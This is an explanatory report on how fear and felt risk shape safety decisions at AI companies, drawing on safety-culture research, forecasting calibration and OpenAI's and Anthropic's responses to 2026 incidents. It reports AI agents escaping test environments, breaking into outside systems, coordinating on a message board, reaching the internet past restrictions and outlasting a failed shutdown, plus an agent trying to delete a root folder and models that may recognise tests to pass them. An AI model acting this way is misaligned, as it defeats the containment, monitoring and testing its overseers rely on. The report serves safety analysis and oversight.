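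An alarming event is more likely to improve a decision if people were taking too few precautions beforehand, as homeowners probably were. It also helps if the next situation resembles the last one and the safer-looking alternative is not more dangerous. Finally, people need to find out when they have been too cautious as well as when they have been too careless. A doctor who withholds warfarin may never connect the decision with a later stroke. (Researchers who study expert intuition have set out similar conditions for trusting it.)

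The Hugging Face break-in meets some of these conditions. OpenAI had missed several warning signs, so its earlier precautions were evidently too weak. OpenAI will also build its next models with much the same methods, so an incident with one model is better evidence about its successor than one birth is about the next. But new models have new abilities, which limits the resemblance.

The other conditions are harder to meet. Developers disagree about whether a company that slows down alone makes the world safer or just lets a rival take the lead. They will also rarely learn that they were too cautious, because they don't see whether a model they held back would have been harmless. Altman said that progress on safety would probably set OpenAI's pace. His priorities may have changed, but we can't tell from his statement whether the resulting decisions are better.

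Fear could also make safety work too narrow. Suppose a team has 100 hours to test a model and normally splits them evenly between checking whether it can break out of its test environment and checking whether it deceives its users. After a model breaks out, the team might spend 90 hours on containment and 10 on deception. That would be right if the team had been neglecting containment and wrong if deception was the greater danger, but the team can't tell which is true from how frightened it is.

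A study could test this directly by asking developers to rate their worry and estimate the risk, then having them review realistic proposals to release a model, some with a serious fault planted by the researchers. Repeating the exercise after a real incident would show whether the developers who had become more worried also made better decisions. The researchers would need to count the safe releases each developer blocked as well as the faults each one missed, because a developer who rejected every proposal out of fear would miss no faults.

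## How does felt risk affect safety culture in AI companies?

A developer who is frightened of a model can rarely stop it alone. Someone with authority has to listen and be willing to give something up, such as a launch date. Whether that happens depends largely on safety culture, the shared values and habits that determine how much weight an organisation gives safety when it conflicts with other aims. Most research on safety culture has looked at nuclear plants, oil companies and factories. The evidence on AI companies consists of interviews, public statements and what OpenAI and Anthropic did after their models broke into other organisations' systems in 2026.

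### From Chernobyl to questionnaires

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 review of the Chernobyl accident. Its 1991 report *Safety Culture* (INSAG-4) defined it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that give nuclear safety the attention it deserves "as an overriding priority". This definition does not require anyone to be afraid. Managers contribute by setting policies, responsibilities and budgets, and staff by asking questions, working carefully and telling others what they find.

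Chernobyl shows the limits of what worried staff can do. The group's 1986 review mostly blamed the operators, but in 1992 it put more weight on the reactor's design and on poor safety culture throughout the Soviet nuclear industry. Specialists had known since 1983 that inserting the control rods could briefly raise the reactor's power, but the operators had no adequate warning of this and would not have known even if they had been more anxious. Similarly, the leaders of OpenAI's security response had not heard about the message board that another team had seen agents using.

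Researchers cannot observe a culture directly, so they often measure safety climate, the staff's shared view of how much priority safety currently gets. The psychologist Dov Zohar published an influential questionnaire in 1980, after trying it in 20 Israeli factories. Workers rate statements about, for example, whether managers act on safety concerns, and researchers check that people in the same group agree before averaging their answers. Suppose ten engineers rate the statement "My manager would delay a release over an unresolved safety concern" from 1 to 5. The average is 3 if all ten answer 3, but also if five answer 1 and five answer 5. In the second case the engineers do not share a safety climate, and they probably work for two very different managers.

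In *Safety Climate and Injuries*, Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010) found that injuries predicted an organisation's safety climate better than its climate predicted injuries. They pooled earlier studies, some of which had measured climate first and counted injuries afterwards, while others had compared climate with injuries that had already happened.

More injuries were associated with a worse safety climate, so accidents do not generally convince workers that their employer has become more careful. Workers may instead take an injury as evidence of what their managers care about. If AI developers react in the same way, a survey of OpenAI's staff in August 2026 would have revealed more about how July's incident had affected them than about the chance of another. Beus and colleagues also found that workers' perception of management's commitment to safety predicted injuries more reliably than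 the other aspects of climate they compared.

Chronic unease, a manager's lasting discomfort and concern about whether risks are under control, is the closest idea in this literature to felt risk. Fruhen, Flin and McLeod (2014), in *Chronic Unease for Safety in Managers*, proposed five components: a tendency to worry, pessimism, vigilance, flexible thinking and "requisite imagination", the ability to picture what could go wrong. Worry and pessimism resemble fear, but the rest are habits of attention and thought. After a month without alarms, for example, a manager with chronic unease would check that the alarms work.

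Altman had his visceral reaction only after an incident, and that kind of fear may fade. Chronic unease is supposed to last through quiet periods, when people are most likely to start accepting deviations as normal. But Fruhen and colleagues based their proposal on a literature review and did not test whether uneasy managers have fewer accidents.

### Who is worried, and about what

Jan Leike made the best-known complaint about safety culture at an AI company before 2026 when he resigned from OpenAI in May 2024. He and Ilya Sutskever had led its Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI much smarter than people. Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He added that his team had struggled to get computing power, although OpenAI had promised it a fifth of what the company had secured by July 2023. His account gives one side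 of a long argument with OpenAI's leaders, which he had lost. If it is right, having a team of worried researchers did not change how the company divided its resources.

Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, had also worked at OpenAI. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, quotes him as writing that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to act as responsibly. On this account, feeling the risk strongly did not stop Anthropic's staff from racing. However, Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, and he had left OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in, which may have changed how his former colleagues felt about the risks.

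Developers outside the frontier companies often worry about more ordinary risks. Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 developers at IBM who build products around AI agents. Each developer ranked five risks they had earlier marked as relevant to their product and explained their ranking. They prioritized risks that could make the agent do its job badly (14 of the 35 mentioned this), put users off (13), cause failures after launch (12) or break regulations (11). They ranked wider harms, such as job losses, lower.

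All 35 had already worked on reducing their products' risks, and many described what got in the way.

| Obstacle to reducing risk | Developers who described it |
|---|---|
| Engineering cost | 22 |
| Limited responsibility for the part at fault | 15 |
| A less useful or less accurate agent | 12 |
| Competing business priorities | 10 |
| Time pressure | 9 |
| Higher running costs | 6 |
| Other teams with different priorities | 6 |

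These counts include only what developers mentioned in conversation, so a developer who did not mention time pressure may still have felt it. One developer's agent tried to find and delete a computer's root folder, which contains all its other files, and IBM's cybersecurity team flagged it. The same developer still put off work on another risk, that the agent would exploit users' trust, because it was not urgent for the product. Another developer said that when results could not be reproduced despite their best efforts, it was "basically the organization's responsibility".

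In *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap between awareness and action. They interviewed 18 people who build software on existing AI models and surveyed another 86. Developers were generally well aware of safety concerns but often did too little about them, especially when choosing a model, and they lacked concrete guidelines. Neither study measured fear or sampled people who train frontier models, but both show that knowing about a risk is of limited use to a developer who lacks the time, budget or authority to deal with it.

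### What OpenAI did after the break-in

OpenAI took a series of steps between July and November 2026. (Astra was one of its upcoming models and had no part in the break-in.)

| When | What OpenAI did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| After the July break-in | Paused model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access | The break-in |
| 7 August | Paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements | Tests could not rule out "Critical" hacking abilities |
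| Announced 18 August | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models meant for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold | The break-in, the Astra results and rapid research progress |
| 20 September to 1 October | Stopped one training run, then paused all training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | A model had reached the internet |
| Late September | Shelved a model due for release in October | Poor results in alignment tests |
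| 18 November | Published new rules for models from training to release | The growing risks of frontier models |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the August measures. The two-week pause applied to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring system, which pages the safety, security and research teams when it finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

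The new arrangements soon failed. On 20 September, an agent meant to work from a stored copy of the web got past its restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown did not work and the model kept running for another two and a half hours. OpenAI's safety case, its argument that the training was safe enough to run, depended on the model being unable to reach the live internet. OpenAI acknowledged "a gap in our controls over network restrictions" in a statement quoted in Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). It resumed training 11 days later with no live internet access, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

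OpenAI shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), quoted OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying the model fell short of company standards on alignment. Moveable Feed's *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026) says the company cancelled the release after its own researchers raised concerns. A healthy safety culture should work this way, though outsiders cannot see how hard the researchers had to push.

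OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out the November rules, which require one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. A central system can also halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. Several of the new rules target the failures of July and September, much as doctors guard against the last complication they saw. But OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over its alignment, so containment was not its only concern.

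### Did OpenAI's own rules require an earlier pause?

OpenAI's written policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. If a model under development reaches Critical, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes two ways a model can reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. The model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

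In late July, several AI safety advocates argued that the models behind the Hugging Face break-in had probably met this standard, so OpenAI should already have halted their development. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* that OpenAI did not say whether it agreed. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, thought the models met the standard on a plain reading, but acknowledged that the flaws they had used might not count as "all severity levels".

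Johnson's doubt applies only to the first route to Critical. The second route depends on whether Hugging Face counts as a well-defended target, which is also debatable because the agents had found working credentials exposed on the internet. The advocates therefore have a strong case, but the policy is too vague to settle the question.

Critics had clashed with OpenAI over the policy before. In February, they said that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the High level without the required protections against misaligned behaviour. OpenAI replied that these protections applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated this ability, but the July agents had operated for days.

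OpenAI interprets its own safety policy. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff, recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders make the final decision to approve or reject them, with oversight from a board committee. How worried those leaders are could therefore affect what the policy requires in practice.

### Fear, rules, pressure or evidence?

The Astra decision of 7 August can be explained without felt alarm. Tests had produced a worrying result, and the company's own framework, which predated the break-in, called for stronger safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by that framework.

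Alarm may still have influenced how OpenAI read the rules. In February it interpreted its policy narrowly and concluded that the extra protections did not apply. In August it acted because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the threshold, which is a more cautious standard than waiting for proof. The break-in could have made its leaders less willing to take chances. But Astra was also a more capable model, which could explain the difference even if its leaders were no more alarmed than before.

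The cause of the two-week pause is less clear. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*), but its announcement listed the break-in first among the developments that had added urgency. OpenAI had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety, so the timing suggests a connection. OpenAI is also preparing to sell shares, which gives it a reason to present its decisions as planned.

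Outside pressure was growing over the same weeks. More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", and several people responsible for safety had recently left OpenAI, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems. In Axios's *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, said that even more researchers would have left without a pause. If he is right, ordinary employees' worry may have affected the company because they could resign, whether or not its leaders shared that worry.

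The September pause had a more direct cause. OpenAI had learned that an assumption behind its safety case was false, and people can stop a training run for that reason without being frightened.

The best evidence for a change in culture comes from Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. Brockman said that OpenAI had moved a quarter of its production engineers to securing its own systems, and he described "a cultural change in a lot of ways". The interviewer asked why OpenAI had not done this earlier, since it had been talking about models with hacking skills since February. Brockman answered that earlier models would have found far fewer flaws, but conceded that a couple of months earlier might also have been the right time.

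His answer fits the idea that OpenAI knew about a danger for months and acted only once it felt real. It also fits the simpler explanation he gave, that better tools had made the work more worthwhile. To distinguish between these explanations, an investigator would need the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations from before and after July and a record of which ones the leadership rejected.

### Anthropic's response

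Anthropic also had to deal with break-ins that summer. Its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. Staff had accidentally given them internet access, whereas OpenAI's models had escaped from a closed environment.

In a 186-page report published on 14 August, four days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic argued that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in the report. Axios called this a reversal of roles, because Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious of the two in public. By 9 September, Nolan was reporting that both companies had taken steps to pause training while they investigated their incidents, though both were also reportedly working on more powerful models.

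If Coxon is right about the staff, the company with the more worried workforce was slower to announce a pause. That counts against a simple link between fear and restraint, but two companies are far too few to test that link. Anthropic's incidents had a more mundane cause, and its safeguards may have been better. In that case, carrying on could have been the right decision.

### Why frightened people keep going

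Samuel Marks of Anthropic thinks senior staff are the most concerned about risk, but says companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Fear of competitors can outweigh fear of catastrophe. Suppose a company puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% if it and its rival both race, 5% if both slow down, and 19% if it slows down alone. Slowing down alone would mean giving up the lead to reduce the chance by one percentage point. If an incident frightened the company into doubling all its estimates, the reduction would still be only two points.

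Now suppose the company considers its rival careless and thinks that slowing down on its own would raise the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 22%. If both estimates double, to 40% and 44%, the apparent benefit of racing doubles from two percentage points to four. The company therefore has more reason to race as it becomes more frightened. But the belief that it is more careful than its rival is convenient for any company that wants to win, and two rivals cannot both be right about this.

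In either case, the large reduction in risk comes only if both companies slow down, which is why many of the worried people ask for coordination. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman told OpenAI's staff in September that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has also supported binding rules for all companies.

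Resignations can make a company less likely to hear safety objections, even if the remaining employees are no less afraid. Suppose 20 of 100 employees would object to an unsafe release, and the company picks five people at random to review each one. The chance that at least one reviewer would object is about 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). If ten of the 20 resign in protest, only ten of the remaining 90 would object, and the chance drops to about 45%.

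People who leave can speak more freely, and Coxon's resignation drew far more attention than an internal memo would have. If Freedman is right, the threat of leaving may also have helped cause OpenAI's pause. But each employee can leave only once, and a company that replaces those who leave with less worried people will face less pressure next time.

### Gestures and overreactions

A sceptic could see OpenAI's pauses as being for show. The August pause lasted two weeks, and much of the company's research and product work continued during it. OpenAI had released Astra by 9 September, about a month after it said it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities. It also told reporters that it had begun training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August. The failed shutdown in September suggests that making a safeguard work is harder than announcing it.

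However, the measures were too expensive to be only for show. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold after the two weeks ended, accepted the extra monitoring costs, and later withheld a model it had intended to sell. Outside experts told Fortune that the computing power for investigating the break-in alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who has often criticised the company, called the August pause a positive sign. She argued that the length of a pause matters less than whether a company gives itself enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard.

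Alarm can also make an organisation overreact. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany shut down about half of its nuclear capacity. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, found that coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost power, and that deaths from air pollution made up most of the estimated cost. A government made this decision, not a company, and people who give more weight to nuclear waste or rare accidents may still defend it.

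An AI company could make a comparable mistake if it stopped safety research along with everything else. OpenAI's August pause created some risk of this, because alignment experiments need the same clusters and models as other research. OpenAI says it moved safety and alignment work to its more secure systems first, which is a sensible way to limit the damage. Nobody can know whether the pauses did more good than harm, because that depends on what the models would have done without them.

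### What regulators ask for and outsiders can see

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a chapter on the most capable models in which signatories promise to promote a "healthy risk culture". In such a culture, the people responsible for severe risks take a reasoned and balanced approach to them. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

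The code lists signs of such a culture. Leaders explain the company's risk policy to staff, and staff can challenge decisions. Risk assessors are independent enough to avoid bias, and incentives discourage excessive risk-taking. Anonymous surveys show that employees feel comfortable raising concerns, and the company does not retaliate against those who do. These signs are close to what INSAG-4 recommended for nuclear plants. Such a culture also suits a company where people disagree about the danger, because a majority who aren't worried can still protect the right of others to object.

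OpenAI wrote a separate policy, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with the AI Act, and continues to use its Preparedness Framework alongside it.

The most detailed outside comparison of AI companies is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June, before the break-ins. Anthropic came first with 2.66 on a scale where an A+ is 4.3, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. For governance and accountability, Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. No company got more than a D+ for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

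Several findings concern whether worried staff could influence their companies. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published whistleblowing policies. Reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba had not always treated employees who spoke up as well as their policies suggested. They also objected that OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and that it was unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without top executives' approval.

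The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. These changes came before the summer's incidents, so when staff became alarmed, they had weaker written commitments to appeal to.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it may undervalue safety culture because it relies on documents and observable practices. The anonymous surveys in the EU code could help fill that gap, but they are only an example in the code, and companies do not have to publish the results.

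## How can felt risk be brought closer to the evidence?

Developers cannot tell from their fear alone whether it is too strong, too weak or about right. To check, someone has to record what they expected and compare it with what happened. Researchers have developed methods for doing this and for giving people a more accurate sense of rare events, mostly in fields such as weather forecasting, aviation and investing. AI companies use only some of these methods.

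### What calibration can mean for a feeling

Stated odds are calibrated when they match how often the events happen. For example, it should rain on about 30% of the days when a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. Fear can't be checked this way because it isn't measured as a probability, so nobody can say whether seven out of ten is the right amount of worry for a 5% risk.

A feeling can still follow the evidence. Worry should be greater about more dangerous systems. It should also rise after some results and fall after others, like a probability under the averaging rule.

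A team could also check how well its developers' worry predicts serious faults. Suppose developers rate their worry about 100 model versions before testing them. Six of the 20 versions rated seven or higher turn out to have a serious fault, as do four of the other 80. A high rating then goes with a 30% chance of a serious fault, and a lower rating with a 5% chance. A developer who rates a version seven and assumes it is broken could learn to estimate a 30% chance instead.

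### Scoring stated odds

The usual measure of a forecaster's accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. Each event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. The score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so a lower score is better.

Suppose a safety team lists 20 incidents it fears in the coming year, and two of them happen. One forecaster had given each incident a 10% chance, while another, after a fright, had given each 40%.

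10% every time: (2 × 0.9² + 18 × 0.1²) / 20 = 0.09

40% every time: (2 × 0.6² + 18 × 0.4²) / 20 = 0.18

The fright doubled the error in the estimate. Twenty incidents are enough to show that 40% was too high. If each had a 40% chance of happening, independently of the rest, two or fewer would have happened less than 1% of the time. But twenty is too few to distinguish 10% from 20%, since a true rate of 20% would produce two or fewer about a fifth of the time.

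Calibration alone is also of limited use. The forecaster who always said 10% was perfectly calibrated but didn't help anyone decide which incidents to prepare for. Someone who said 60% for the two incidents that happened and 5% for the rest would have scored about 0.02.

The score gives only a small penalty for complacency. A forecaster who said 0% every time would get 0.10, barely worse than the 10% forecaster, despite ruling out both incidents that occurred. A company that cares most about missed disasters should therefore count them separately or use a logarithmic score, which gives an infinite penalty when an event forecast as impossible happens.

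### When a gut feeling deserves trust

Few developers have a long record of scored forecasts, so colleagues often have to judge a person's alarm by other means. In their 2009 paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Daniel Kahneman, known for showing how intuition misleads people, and Gary Klein, who studied how well firefighters and nurses use it, set two conditions for trusting intuition. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the person must have had a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

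Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not say how. Researchers asked them about specific cases and found a set of cues, some of which were missing from the medical literature. These cues then went into a training programme for new nurses. Long-term political forecasting meets neither condition, and the experts the psychologist Philip Tetlock studied did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers.

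AI work includes tasks of both kinds. The table applies the two conditions to four of these tasks. Its entries are inferences, because nobody seems to have tested developers' intuitions in this way.

| Judgement | Reliable cues? | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| This training run is about to fail | Yes, similar failures recur | Hours or days |
| Something is odd in this agent's log | Some, but new models fail in new ways | Hours or days, if anyone investigates |
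| This model will behave as well after release as in tests | Weak, because a model may recognise a test | Months, and some failures go unnoticed |
| A future model will escape human control | None that anyone has confirmed | None until it happens |

Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for professionals who are skilled at some of their tasks but not others, which they think is the norm. A developer with an excellent feel for training runs may have no special feel for the odds of an AI takeover, and may not notice the difference. Confidence is a poor guide to whether a judgment is sound, because it depends more on how consistent the evidence is than on how good it is. Weak but repetitive evidence can make people very confident, which is a particular danger where colleagues repeat the same alarming story to one another.

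Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein borrow the example of an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue and did not wash his hands between patients, so he infected the people he had picked out and made his predictions come true. An AI team that retrains a model whenever it misbehaves in a test could instead be falsely reassured. The model will pass the tests if it has stopped misbehaving, but also if it has learned to recognise the tests.

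Developers' unease deserves the most trust when it comes from noticing that a situation fits no pattern they know. Experienced people are often good at noticing this, and Kahneman and Klein count that ability as a sign of real expertise. So a developer's sense that a log looks strange is a good reason to investigate it, even if their guess about what it means is unreliable.

### How AI forecasts have fared

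Forecasters can be well calibrated in many fields. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million settled questions and contracts. The collective forecasts generally matched how often events occurred, but they were systematically biased in some of the most consequential areas. Progress in AI has been harder to predict, and most people have underestimated it.

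In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions about AI, including his own. The public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only company leaders mostly overestimated it, and only slightly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found a similar pattern in a 2022 tournament. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, while experts had given them 24.6%.

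| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open maths problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median AI researcher, December 2024) | September 2026 |
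| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | It did |

Some forecasts have been accurate. Epoch AI, a research group, collected forecasts for the end of 2025 and found the median about right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two more. The large miss was on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, where models beat the median forecast by 20 percentage points. Most forecasters also correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment or economic growth so far. Many of the misses probably share a cause, so they are weaker evidence of a general failing than the same number of independent misses would be. Todd attributes many of his own misses to doubting that a faster trend, which began in 2024, would continue.

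However, the errors have continued. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes an April and May survey of its expert panel. The median expert expected that by the end of the year, AI would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, a new result put the figure at 3.1 hours. Scott Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) notes that AI systems now forecast ordinary questions at least as well as the best humans, but that they too have underestimated AI. In the summer of 2026, the top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year.

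Developers who were shocked by the pace of progress were therefore not alone, and they were right to raise their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives one way to work out how much more worried they should be as a result. It asked the panel about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Leaving aside the cases in between, someone who accepts those figures and moves from a 25% to a 75% chance of rapid progress should double their estimate of catastrophe, from 4% to 8%. Someone whose fear has grown tenfold needs some further reason.

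The panel also expected greater benefits from faster progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, which covers the June and July survey, the median expert expected American life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 years after rapid progress and 85 after slow progress. The panel's estimates of risk and benefit rose together, the opposite of what the affect heuristic would produce.

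### Simulated experience

People who learn about a risk from a few dozen outcomes usually see too few rare events, and people who read the odds instead may misunderstand them. A simulator avoids both problems by showing people hundreds of outcomes drawn at the correct rate.

In 2011, Robin Hogarth and Emre Soyer gave people seven well-known probability puzzles, including the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show contestant must decide whether to switch doors. Participants answered with and without a simulation they could run. Even those with no training in statistics answered accurately after watching the simulated results, and many preferred this to working from a description. In 2013, Christine Kaufmann, Martin Weber and Emily Haisley had people divide money between a safe fund and a risky one. Some read about the risky fund's returns, while others drew sample returns one at a time or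 used a tool that combined sampling with a graph. Both kinds of sampling led people to put more into the risky fund. Those who used the combined tool also understood the fund better, and the researchers found no sign that they were less happy with the results.

So simulated experience can make people bolder. It improves decisions when it corrects a mistake, such as the investors' overestimate of how often losses would occur.

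An AI company could build a similar tool that lets staff draw real agent runs at random from its logs, including both failures and clean runs. If one run in 20 does something harmful, 1,000 draws would show about 50 failures in a few minutes. If a failure happens only once in 10,000 runs, 1,000 draws would miss it about 90% of the time, so the tool would also need a graph. No frontier AI company appears to have publicly described such a tool. It would not help with the risk of AI takeover, because there are no logs of one to draw from and a simulator would only reflect its designer's assumptions.

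### Reporting near misses in confidence

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner preparing to land near Washington flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

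In 1976, the US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System to pass on such warnings. Pilots, controllers and others send their reports to NASA, which cannot punish them, rather than to the regulator. NASA's analysts look for hazards, remove names and other identifying details, and publish what is left. Someone who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though crimes and accidents are excluded. The system has received more than two million reports. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but for so many reasons that nobody can say how much the reports contributed.

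Reports can help calibrate people's sense of risk by letting them learn from many more close calls than they could experience themselves. How analysts word a report also matters, because in experiments people took more care after a near miss when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. But the number of reports depends on how willing people are to send them. A company would also have to publish the number of runs, since twelve reports of agents leaving their test environment in 4,000 runs is 100 times the rate of twelve in 400,000.

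An AI version would let an engineer report an oddity such as the OpenAI agents' message board without fear of blame. The whistleblowing policies at OpenAI and Anthropic are for reporting wrongdoing, so they don't fit odd events that harmed nobody very well. California requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state, but most near misses are less serious. The large companies have agreed to share some information about threats and vulnerabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. None of these is a confidential system run by a neutral party, and no frontier company seems to take part in one.

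### Imagining the failure in advance

In a premortem, as Kahneman and Klein describe it, a team goes over its plan before starting, then imagines that the project has ended in disaster. Everyone has two minutes to write down all the reasons why. The facilitator then collects reasons from each person in turn, beginning with the leader.

The method relies on a finding that people think of more criticisms when they are told an outcome is certain than when they are asked what might happen. The method also makes criticism part of the task, which helps because people tend to stop voicing their doubts as an organisation commits to a plan. If the leader lists reasons for failure first, it is easier for others to add their own.

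The evidence that premortems work is thin. In 2010, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins had 178 students assess a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than other methods such as listing pros and cons did. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident, and the study could not show whether the plan would have worked.

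In a premortem before a round of tests like the one in July 2026, an AI team might imagine that its agents had attacked another company and write down how it happened. Someone might well have thought of impossible tasks, shared storage or passwords exposed on the internet. Frontier companies have specialists who look for such flaws. Anthropic set up a team under Evan Hubinger in 2024 to find ways its alignment methods could fail. Such work is slower and more thorough than a premortem, but it does not draw out the doubts of the people running the project. If any frontier company holds premortems routinely, it has not published the results.

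### Thresholds fixed before the event

A company that sets thresholds in advance relies less on people's fear matching the actual risk. It decides in calm conditions which results will trigger which actions, then takes those actions when the results appear, however anyone feels.

The best evidence comes from studies of individuals. In 2006, Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran pooled 94 tests of plans in the form "if X happens, I will do Y". On average, such plans improved goal achievement by 0.65 standard deviations, which would raise a 50% success rate to about 74%. Most of the plans concerned private goals such as exercise or study, and none put a colleague's product launch at risk.

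In organisations, the timing of a rule affects how much resistance it meets. Morton Thiokol's engineers proposed their 53°F limit for the space shuttle Challenger on the evening before the flight, and Lawrence Mulloy, who managed NASA's booster programme, objected that this was a bad time to invent new launch criteria. If the limit had been in the rules for a year, the managers who wanted to fly would have had to argue for an exception.

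AI companies have taken this method further than any other described here. Anthropic published a policy in 2023 that tied safeguards to specified levels of capability, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. OpenAI's newer monitoring rules are more concrete, with a 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm. The capability thresholds have been less dependable, as the dispute over OpenAI's "Critical" level showed.

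A useful threshold would name a measurement, a number, an action and a person who can order it. "Stop the run if any agent contacts an outside address, on the authority of the engineer on duty" leaves little to argue about. The threshold should also state what evidence would allow work to resume, or else people will add restrictions after each scare and never remove them. The people who set a threshold can still get it wrong, especially if they have never felt the danger, but writing it down lets others object before the team is under pressure to meet a launch date.

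### Demonstrations of misbehaviour

Researchers can also stage demonstrations of a model misbehaving. These make the risk vivid without the harm of a real incident, but the researchers choose what the audience sees.

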